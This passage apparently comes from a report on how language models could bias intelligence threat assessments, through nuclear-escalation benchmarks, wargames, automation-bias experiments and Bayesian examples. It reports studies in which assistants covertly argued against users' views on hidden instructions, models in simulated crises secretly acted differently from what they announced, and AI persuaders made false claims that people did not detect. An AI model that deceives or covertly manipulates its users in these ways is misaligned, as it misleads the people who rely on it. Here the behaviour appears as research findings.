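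Some of these explanations fit a negative view of China and others a favourable one. A model might recommend restraint to Beijing because it predicts that China will act recklessly, or because it predicts that China will act peacefully and restraint is consistent with that prediction. The figures of 50 and 35 would be the same in either case, so they don't show whether models tend to treat rivals as hostile.

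Comparing opponents would reveal more. Researchers could keep the United States as the country receiving advice and change only its opponent, from France to China. If the model then recommended more force, it might be because it rated China as more dangerous, but it might also be because it gave less weight to harm to China or rated a compromise with France as more likely to last. Jensen and colleagues list the effect of the opposing country as a subject for future work.

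The advice could still matter a great deal to officials who use models to draft options. If American and Chinese officials consulted the same model during the same crisis, the model would more often advise the Americans to escalate. That could be dangerous no matter how the model judged either side's intentions.

### Advice in nuclear crises

Newer models produced a different ranking of countries when the choices included nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The state can hold back, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Each model answered each question five times, with the options in random order.

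On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States, the lowest figure. The other countries did not divide into Western and non-Western groups. France was close to Russia, and China was just below Britain. The United States received some of the most forceful advice in the earlier benchmark but the least nuclear advice in this one. Because the two tests used different models and scenarios, they can't show whether models have changed, but they do show that a country's ranking in one kind of crisis doesn't carry over to another.

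Some of these differences may reflect real policies. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. When the researchers read a small sample of the models' explanations, a quarter of those written for China mentioned that promise. Ignoring it would make the advice worse. In their 2025 paper, Jensen and colleagues called the differences between countries "country-specific biases", but they now say that calling such a difference a bias would require a neutral reference point.

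The models also answered the same question inconsistently. All five answers to an escalation question matched only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 percent of questions and Gemini on 13 percent. A duty officer who asks once would not know whether the recommendation was the model's usual answer.

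The researchers tested framing directly by adding sentences that described the crisis as a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, another Chinese model. The other five models showed no significant change. Replacing the United States with North Korea made a larger difference, about 21 points on average.

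Every model recommended actually using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary written before the two presidents met in May 2026, reported that DeepSeek did so more than 10 percent of the time. That figure came from an earlier version of the study with seven models, and the August 2026 paper does not support it. The commentary also warned about Chinese models, but the paper found that these models differed. GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often of all the models, while Baidu's ERNIE chose them least often.

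### Models as leaders in simulated crises

Other researchers make models play the leaders of states over many turns. In the best-known early example, a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, models ran invented countries. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, some built up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. At least one other wargame study from the period found that AI did not necessarily lead to escalation. All these studies used models that are now several generations old.

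*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' simulation to test whether models choose different targets in different parts of the world. In each game, one model ran all six unnamed countries in an air war lasting 14 turns. The setting was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and the rest of the scenario stayed the same. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played ten games per region.

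The choice of model affected targeting more than the region did. Llama attacked at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, in about two-thirds of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. The region had no significant effect on these attacks, but it did affect strikes on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power stations. Gemini chose 1.82 times as many of these sites in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and Llama chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea.

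Ten games per region are too few to rule out smaller effects. Half of the 30 available actions were military strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. More importantly for analysts, Drinkall left the countries unnamed to stop the models from relying on what they had learned about real ones. The study therefore tests whether a region's name changes how a model fights, but not how the model would judge China or Russia.

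*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to an analyst's task because the models had to predict their opponents' moves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war.

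At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Full nuclear war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation randomly made some actions more extreme than the player intended. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

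GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. But a test with only open-ended games would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it was in the games with deadlines.

Payne measured the forecasts on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for full nuclear war. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's actual move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 and Gemini also tended to err in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to be 43 points less aggressive than they were, so as an adviser it would tend to miss attacks. Gemini expected them to be 55 points more aggressive, so it would tend to raise false alarms.

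Some of the worst forecasts resemble Israel's error in 1973, when an earlier false alarm made analysts slower to believe the real one. In one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly announced escalation and then held back. On the final turn, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign, which the simulation's accident rule turned into full nuclear war. In another game, Claude was winning with one turn left and wrote that GPT-5.2's "resolve may be cracking". Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

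Payne also found what this report calls mirror imaging. Once a crisis approached nuclear use, Claude often went further than it had announced and described this as a deliberate strategy. GPT-5.2, which usually did what it had announced in open-ended games, attributed Claude's behaviour to poor self-control. GPT-5.2 seems to have assumed that a competent opponent would act as GPT-5.2 itself did.

These examples are suggestive, but each pair of different models played only six games. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, such as a reputation for being unpredictable, so some of what look like a model's own tendencies may have come from the instructions. Because both countries were invented, the forecasts can't show whether a model would expect more aggression from Russia than from France on the same evidence.

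### How closely the tests resemble an analyst's work

Multiple-choice questions make thousands of answers easy to compare, but they leave out much of what a good adviser would suggest. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their nuclear questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 19 percent of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options did not allow. The reported rates of refusal to cooperate on arms control may therefore overstate how often some models would refuse in a conversation.

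The number of options can also change how aggressive a model appears. In the CSIS benchmark, models chose a high level of intervention less often when a moderate one was available. A real crisis has no fixed list of options, and analysts often want a summary or a draft judgment instead of a choice. Counting multiple-choice answers would not detect a slant in such a text, which could appear as a loaded verb or a missing fact, as in the duty officer's two versions.

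Researchers who invent scenarios can keep everything constant except the countries, but they also remove the history that makes a judgment reasonable. Real events preserve that history, but the model may already know the outcome. For example, the Security Council votes are public, so a model may have read about some of them in training, which makes its errors harder to interpret as errors of prediction.

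Most of the models in these tests are also out of date. Salnikov and colleagues, Choi and colleagues and the first CSIS benchmark all used models from around the GPT-4o generation. Even GPT-5.2, used in both nuclear studies, is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which Chupilkin questioned about Ukraine. Knipper and colleagues found that newer models could be much less susceptible to framing, so percentages from older models are a poor guide to current systems. Newer models may still have national leanings, since Chupilkin found that their answers varied with the language of the question.

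Few of the tests compare models' answers with people's. Jensen and colleagues did not collect expert answers to their scenarios, partly because experts disagree so much that they would have needed a large and varied group. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a model that recommends force in 45 percent of crises is more hawkish than the officials it would advise.

The largest gap is that none of these tests has a model judge whether a real state's forces are deployed to attack or to train, as the duty officer must when a neighbour's brigades have their bridges but no reservists. Choi and colleagues asked models to predict only how real states would vote on resolutions. Payne's models had to infer an opponent's plans from conflicting signs, but the opponent was another model in charge of an invented country. Chupilkin asked about Russia's motives for a war that had already begun.

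## How people respond to advice from a machine

A slanted answer does little harm if the analyst notices the slant and corrects for it. Psychologists studied how people respond to advice from machines, often in pilots, long before language models existed. They found that people sometimes rely on machines too much and sometimes too little. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of a useful machine "disuse".

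### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can cause errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong cue from the machine, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. A duty officer makes an error of commission if a model's summary describes Country A's brigades as "massed" for an attack and the officer copies this into a warning without reading the reports. If the summary leaves out that Country A has called up no reservists, and the officer never looks for this, the error is one of omission.

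Errors of commission led to two accidents involving American Patriot missiles in 2003, which killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The organisation's habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings made the accidents more likely.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is the failure to monitor a machine closely enough. Researchers had usually studied the two separately, but the paper argues that both result from how people divide their attention. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and monitoring the machine competes with the others for attention. Both experts and beginners are susceptible, and simple practice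 or training does not remove the problem.

An AI system's good record can lead people to check its advice less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A duty officer with 40 summaries to read will probably give the least attention to the source that has been right all month.

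Framing bias can slant a summary that passes every factual check. An analyst who compares ten of its sentences with the original reports and finds them all correct has good reason to check fewer next time. But this kind of check cannot reveal facts the summary left out, so it may increase the analyst's trust in a misleading summary.

### Identifying aircraft with a machine's help

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of the experiments on automation bias in a national security setting. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

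Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five pictures and then had ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and some of the aircraft's features hidden. After they answered, a "team member" gave advice and they could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, had either finished extensive testing or was still undergoing it, and was either right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice.

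People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on a single index of their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. After receiving AI advice, people at the bottom of the index had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer. The chance peaked at 25 percent for people further up and fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it. However, only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

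Participants also changed their answers more often in harder rounds and less often if they had done well in practice. They changed most often after advice from a human when the adviser had finished its testing, but more often after advice from an AI when the adviser was still being tested.

These figures measure reliance, which is not always a mistake. The 25 percent includes participants who switched from a wrong answer to a right one as well as those who did the reverse. The participants were also members of the public, and their task was to identify aircraft by sight. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute because fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice, and there is no obvious reason for them to respond differently. That argument is weaker for assessments of a country's intentions, which depend on years of knowledge about that country. Intentions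 are also harder to check, because participants could compare an aircraft's wings with a guide, but an officer has no picture that shows what Country A's president has decided.

A machine's bias can persist in people's own judgments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33 percent of the trials in which the AI's answer differed from theirs, and interacting with the AI increased their own bias. This was another perceptual task, but it suggests that removing a biased model might not immediately remove its influence.

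### Writing with a slanted assistant

Text experiments are closer to an analyst's work. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the early model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue to some participants that social media was good and to others that it was bad.

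Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for whichever side the assistant favoured. In a later survey, 45 percent of those whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

Most participants did not simply accept text to finish quickly. On average, they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without using any suggestion and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant. Haste still mattered, since the assistant's effect on the posts was almost twice as large among people who wrote for less than 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. People chose their own pace, so other differences between fast and slow writers may explain some of this.

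The participants who agreed with the assistant were the least likely to notice its slant. Only 10 percent of them said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed. An analyst who already suspects Country A of planning an attack may therefore be a poor judge of whether a model is biased against that country.

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately tested a strong slant on a subject where few people have fixed opinions. A later study by some of the same researchers used more contentious subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people took part in the later study's two experiments. Those who saw slanted suggestions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, and people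 who accepted none of the suggestions shifted too. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". A warning that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the shift.

If people can absorb a slant from text they refuse to use, an analyst who rewrites every sentence of a model's draft may still be influenced by it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how. With an opinionated assistant, writers spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on evaluating and developing the ideas in front of them. A duty officer with a blank page might start by asking what the two brigades could be doing, while one with a draft that begins "Country A is preparing an attack" might start by asking whether "preparing" is too strong. The CIA's planned AI co-workers will help draft key judgments, which would put many analysts in the second officer's position.

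Conversation can have a similar influence. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a model before making decisions about them. Without their knowledge, the model had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. In one of the two experiments, participants knew little about the topics, much like an analyst who has just moved to a new country desk.

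Specialists may also anchor on a model's suggestions. *The LLM Effect* (2024) studies this risk in experts who analysed policy documents with a model's help. The task was open-ended, so the experts had no answer key to check the suggestions against. An analyst who asks a model for the main themes in a hundred diplomatic cables has the same problem.

### Forecasting with a flawed assistant

A flawed adviser can still be useful. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult a language model. One group's model gave high-quality advice, following the methods of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The researchers designed another group's model to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). A control group had a less advanced model that gave no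 numerical predictions.

Both assistants improved people's accuracy by 24 to 28 percent over the control group. When the researchers excluded one question that had an outsized effect on the results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 percent and the flawed one by 29 percent. So the quality of the advice probably mattered, although the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.

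The result could have occurred even if people did not recognize the bad advice. The flawed assistant ran on a better model than the control group's, and it may have supplied useful facts and arguments along with its overconfident numbers. The control group's model may also have been less helpful than no model.

More importantly, the flaw had no national direction. An overconfident assistant can exaggerate the chance of war in one answer and the chance of peace in the next. A model with framing bias about Country A may be wrong in the same direction every time, and a good average could hide this. Imagine that an analyst's average Brier score is 0.20 without help, where 0 would be perfect. With a model, it falls to 0.15 on 90 questions about other subjects but rises to 0.30 on ten questions about Country A. The new average is:

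0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.165

The analyst's average error has fallen by more than a sixth, but their error on Country A has risen by half. An agency that looked only at the average would conclude that the model was helping.

### Covert and open persuasion

The writing experiments lasted minutes and gave every participant an assistant slanted on the topic being studied. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slant under conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one, gave participants four weeks to get used to it, and then assigned 3,160 people to different versions for eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.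 The other participants used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little for the study to distinguish from zero, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect was detectable on a more sensitive three-question scale, at 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

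The covert version mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But the shortage of openings doesn't explain the whole gap. Among people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert remarks were also shorter, with sentences naming basic income totaling about 54 words in a typical covert conversation that included them, compared with 212 in an open one.

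*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong open persuasion can be. The study compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, mostly about British policy questions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had prepared in advance. It also increased donations to a charity more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

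The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

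When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. An analyst who uses a model every working day would not have such a long break from it.

### What a slant in routine summaries might do

An analyst responsible for Country A asks about Country A all day, so a slanted model would have far more opportunities to influence them than the covert chatbot had with its users. But repetition might not make the model much more persuasive. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had an average of 1.87 conversations containing covert arguments, compared with 0.78 for those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Both numbers are small, so the result is weak evidence about an analyst who reads several slanted summaries a day.

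A summary also resembles the dense, factual text that was most persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, since it consists almost entirely of claims. But their AI, unlike a model with framing bias, was instructed to persuade, and it could answer people's objections. A summary that calls an exercise "provocative" in passing may have an effect closer to that of the covert chatbot's brief remarks.

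Both studies measured changes of opinion, but a summary can mislead an analyst without changing any opinion. Participants could compare the chatbot's arguments with what they already knew about work, money and government, but an analyst may know nothing about yesterday's troop movements except what is in the summary. The 1-point result is therefore good evidence that a background slant changes people's political views slowly, but not that a lopsided summary would have only a small effect on a particular assessment.

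Users might notice a slant and compensate for it. Participants with the covert chatbot rated it as more biased than the control group did theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it. But the difference in perceived bias was only 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and the chatbot was arguing against participants' beliefs. The experiment had no group whose chatbot covertly supported their views, and Jakesch and colleagues' results suggest that such a group would have noticed less bias.

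### How few experiments involve officers or analysts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public. No published experiment appears to have given serving intelligence analysts slanted summaries about a rival state and measured the effect on their judgments. Experiments on how military personnel respond to AI are also rare. As recently as May 2026, Kahn and colleagues described theirs as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and their participants were students.

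Kahn and colleagues gave Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the survey participants followed it in an estimated 18 percent of rounds and the cadets in 8 percent.

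The cadets also relied more on advisers that had finished testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds with these advisers and 4.6 percent with advisers still being tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain these results, but they can't show that it does, because the academy selects its students and the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

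The cadets' 8 percent result shows that automation bias was reduced but not removed, so it need not conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that simple training does not remove the bias. The cadets also had only one task. If the attention account is right, they might do worse if they had to identify aircraft while answering a radio. The experiment tested only errors of commission, because the adviser never failed to raise an alert when it should have. Missing what a summary leaves out is an error of omission, so the cadets' performance is weak evidence about how well officers would handle framing bias.

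In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). He asked them about using AI in strategic decisions and varied the details of the systems he described. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. The survey measured what officers say they would trust, which may differ from what they do when they have an hour to read 40 summaries.

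A study of financial analysts provides some evidence about professionals in their normal jobs. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied the effects of AI that the data company FactSet added to its platform in 2023. Analysts who adopted it used 40 percent more distinct sources and covered a wider range of topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59 percent. Xue and colleagues think the analysts struggled to combine a more balanced mix of information, especially under heavy workloads. Their explanation fits the attention account and suggests that more sources may not correct a slant. However, analysts predicting company results get much clearer feedback than those judging a rival government's plans.

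*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's own journal, warns that writing with AI could push professional analysts towards the most common interpretation of events and reduce the discussions with mentors through which junior analysts learn to judge evidence. The paper supports this warning with argument, not an experiment. The most common interpretation can be wrong. In 1973, the common interpretation in Israeli military intelligence was that Egypt would not attack, but it did that October.

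### Rejecting good advice

Distrust can be as dangerous as over-reliance. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that one should use it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

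Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, which would make underuse far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. The paper says that its test looked for rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the total is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the expected number is:

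236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

In the analysis, a cadet who was right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept the answer seems to count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine.

A much larger military study, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, also found underuse. In it, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, rather than the automation bias that is widely feared. Explanations of the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more carefully.

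Reluctance to bomb a building on a machine's recommendation may be a reasonable response to the stakes, and it may not carry over to intelligence summaries. An officer who receives a targeting recommendation must decide whether to approve an irreversible action, which is a strong prompt to stop and think. Reading a summary requires no such decision, so an officer who would challenge the recommendation might read the summary without questioning it.

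For an analyst, underuse could mean ignoring a model when it is right about an uncomfortable fact. Suppose a model's output includes the fact that Country A's reservists are still at home, and an analyst who is sure of an attack dismisses this as naive. The analyst then loses one of the main benefits of a second opinion, which is that it may not rest on the office's assumptions.

The same person can also rely too much on a machine when they like its answer and too little when they don't. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted more suggestions when the assistant shared their view. An unbiased model might call 50 of 100 ambiguous troop movements hostile and 50 routine. If an analyst accepts every hostile reading but overrules 20 of the routine ones, the finished assessments will describe 70 movements as hostile. A general warning to distrust the model could make this worse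 if the analyst applies it only to answers that seem too reassuring.

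## How a skewed answer becomes a skewed threat assessment

When an analyst accepts a slanted answer, the damage depends on which part of their judgment about the likelihood of an attack it affects. Under Bayes' rule, a slant can distort the odds of an attack before new evidence arrives, the weight of that evidence (how much more likely it is under an attack than under an exercise), or both.

### One missile unit, several estimates

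Suppose a satellite image shows that Country A's missile unit has left its barracks. Before the image arrived, a well-informed analyst in Country B put the chance of attack preparations at 10 percent and the chance of an exercise at 90 percent. The analyst also estimates that the unit would leave its barracks in 60 percent of attack preparations and 20 percent of exercises, so the move is three times likelier under an attack:

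odds before = 10/90 = 1/9

odds after = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, or a probability of 25 percent

The move should more than double the analyst's estimate, but an exercise is still three times as likely as an attack.

Now suppose the analyst takes the starting figure from a language model that learned about Country A mainly from articles about its wars. The model gives a 30 percent chance of attack preparations, or odds of 3/7. Multiplying by three gives odds of 9/7, or a 56 percent chance. Attack preparations are now the more likely explanation, although nobody has learned anything new about Country A.

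A frame could instead distort the weight of the evidence. Reporters seldom write about a unit that leaves for an exercise and comes home, so a model might underestimate how often this happens. If it assumes that the unit leaves its barracks in 10 percent of exercises instead of 20, the move looks six times as likely if an attack is planned as it does if an exercise is. Starting from the correct 10 percent chance of an attack, the estimate rises to 40 percent. With both errors, the odds are 3/7 × 6 = 18/7, a probability of 72 percent.

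The higher starting figure makes the odds almost four times too high, and the doubled weight then doubles them, so the final odds are almost eight times too high. An analyst who corrects only one of the errors will still overestimate the danger.

A skewed starting figure enters the calculation once, but a skewed weight can enter again with every new sign. If two more signs appear, each independent of the missile unit's move and each three times likelier under an attack, the correct estimate rises to 75 percent. An analyst who started at 30 percent reaches 92 percent. One who started at 10 percent but doubled the weight of all three signs reaches 96 percent, so the error that was smaller at first is now larger.

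A frame can also hide a real threat. The model may start at 3 percent because it learned about Country A mostly from that country's state media. If those media describe nearly every troop movement as training, the model might assume that the missile unit leaves its barracks in 40 percent of exercises. The move would then be only 1.5 times as likely in an attack as in an exercise. The table compares the two cases after the missile unit's move alone.

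| What the frame distorts | Frame that exaggerates the threat | Frame that hides the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% |
| Starting probability (30% or 3%) | 56% | 8% |
| Weight of the move (6 or 1.5) | 40% | 14% |
| Both | 72% | 4% |

Whether these errors matter depends on what the government does at each level of risk. Suppose Country B puts its border troops on alert when the chance of an attack exceeds 20 percent and calls up its reservists when it exceeds 50 percent. The correct estimate of 25 percent leads to an alert. An estimate of 40 percent is 15 points too high but leads to the same response. An estimate of 14 percent is only 11 points too low, but it leaves the troops off alert.

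Analysts often express their estimates in words, which can hide errors of this size. "Country A could be preparing an attack" is defensible whether the probability is 4, 25 or 72 percent. Mandel and Barnes had trouble scoring the vaguer Canadian forecasts, and a reviewer would have as much trouble spotting a skewed estimate behind wording like this.

All the figures in this example are invented, since no published test appears to have measured either distortion for a real state's forces.

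### Explanations the model never offers

Bayes' rule compares only the explanations that someone has put into it. The missile example included two, an attack and an exercise. But Country A might have moved the unit because it feared that Country B was about to strike the barracks. If the model never mentions this possibility, perhaps because most of its training data presents Country A as the aggressor, the analyst may not think of it.

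Suppose the correct starting figures are 10 percent for an attack, 70 percent for an exercise and 20 percent for fear of a strike. A frightened government would be very likely to move its missiles, say in 80 percent of such cases. Multiplying each starting figure by the probability of the move gives:

- attack: 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06
- exercise: 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14
- fear of a strike: 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16

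These add up to 0.36, and dividing each by that total gives 17 percent for an attack, 39 percent for an exercise and 44 percent for fear. Fear, which the model left out, is the most likely explanation. The omission could also lead Country B to order an alert on the border, which would give Country A more reason to expect a strike.

Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this error, because the two-explanation estimate gave 25 percent to an attack and 75 percent to an exercise, which add up to 100. Leaving an explanation out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any amount of evidence.

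The analyst may get a warning if the evidence fits none of the listed explanations well, but the ratio in Bayes' rule can hide the poor fit too. Suppose Country A scatters its missiles through a forest, far from their usual firing positions. If this would happen in 0.6 percent of attack preparations and 0.2 percent of exercises, the ratio is still three and the estimate is still 25 percent. Yet both percentages are so low that the analyst has good reason to suspect that neither explanation is right.

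Analysts have made this kind of error without AI. In 1973, Israeli analysts largely overlooked the possibility of a limited war, and a model that raised it could have helped them.

A user's question can also exclude an explanation. An analyst who asks "Is this an attack or an exercise?" has left out the possibility that the other state is acting out of fear, and a model may choose between the two options given. The omission then looks like the model's judgment, although the analyst introduced it.

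### Five analysts and one model

Offices normally limit individual mistakes by having several people look at the same problem. Suppose five analysts separately judge whether Country A is preparing an attack, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them happen to be wrong together:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

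The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways that exactly three or exactly four of the five analysts can be wrong. The majority therefore errs about 6 percent of the time. But if all five adopt the answer of one model that is wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority is also wrong 20 percent of the time, so five analysts are no more accurate than one.

Not everyone has to use the model for this to happen. If three of the five follow it, they are a majority, and the office's error rate is 20 percent however carefully the other two work. If two follow it and three judge independently, the rate is about 10 percent.

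Agreement among analysts also becomes much less informative. Five analysts who independently reach the same answer are wrong about once in a thousand times, compared with one time in five if they all copied one model. A department head who sees only the five matching judgments can't tell which happened, and may be most confident when the office has done the least checking.

Even without a model, real analysts don't make independent errors, because they read the same reports and often share a theory of the adversary. An unaided office is therefore probably wrong more than 6 percent of the time, so the model compares less badly. A very accurate model could even reduce the office's errors. If it were wrong only 3 percent of the time, an office that copied it would do better than five independent analysts who were each wrong 20 percent of the time.

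An overall error rate can mislead when the errors share a direction. Suppose the model is wrong 3 percent of the time across all subjects but 40 percent of the time about Country A. Everyone who uses it on Country A will tend to make the same mistake in the same crisis. Buying a second model may not help much if its developer trained it on similar text. If Country B's allies use the same model, their analysts may make the same mistake, and Country B will lose a source of disagreement that might have exposed the error.

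### How one answer returns as confirmation

Intelligence services have long worried about circular reporting, in which information from one source reaches an analyst by several routes and appears to be independently confirmed. A model's answer can circulate in the same way.

Suppose that on Monday the duty officer asks a model about the missile unit. The model's answer is that the move probably indicates attack preparations, and the officer copies this into a morning note, attributing it to the model. On Tuesday another desk has a model summarise the week's reporting. The retrieval software finds the note, and the summary includes the line "reporting indicates attack preparations", without the word "probably" or any mention of the model. An allied service rewrites the summary in its own format and sends it back on Thursday. When the duty officer searches on Friday for other reporting on the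 unit, the software returns three documents from three offices, all derived from Monday's answer.

All three documents depend on one satellite image and one machine's interpretation of it. The image justifies an estimate of 25 percent. If the officer treats the documents as separate signs, each three times as likely with an attack as without one, the estimate rises to 75 percent. That would be correct if the signs were independent, but the officer has counted the same sign three times.

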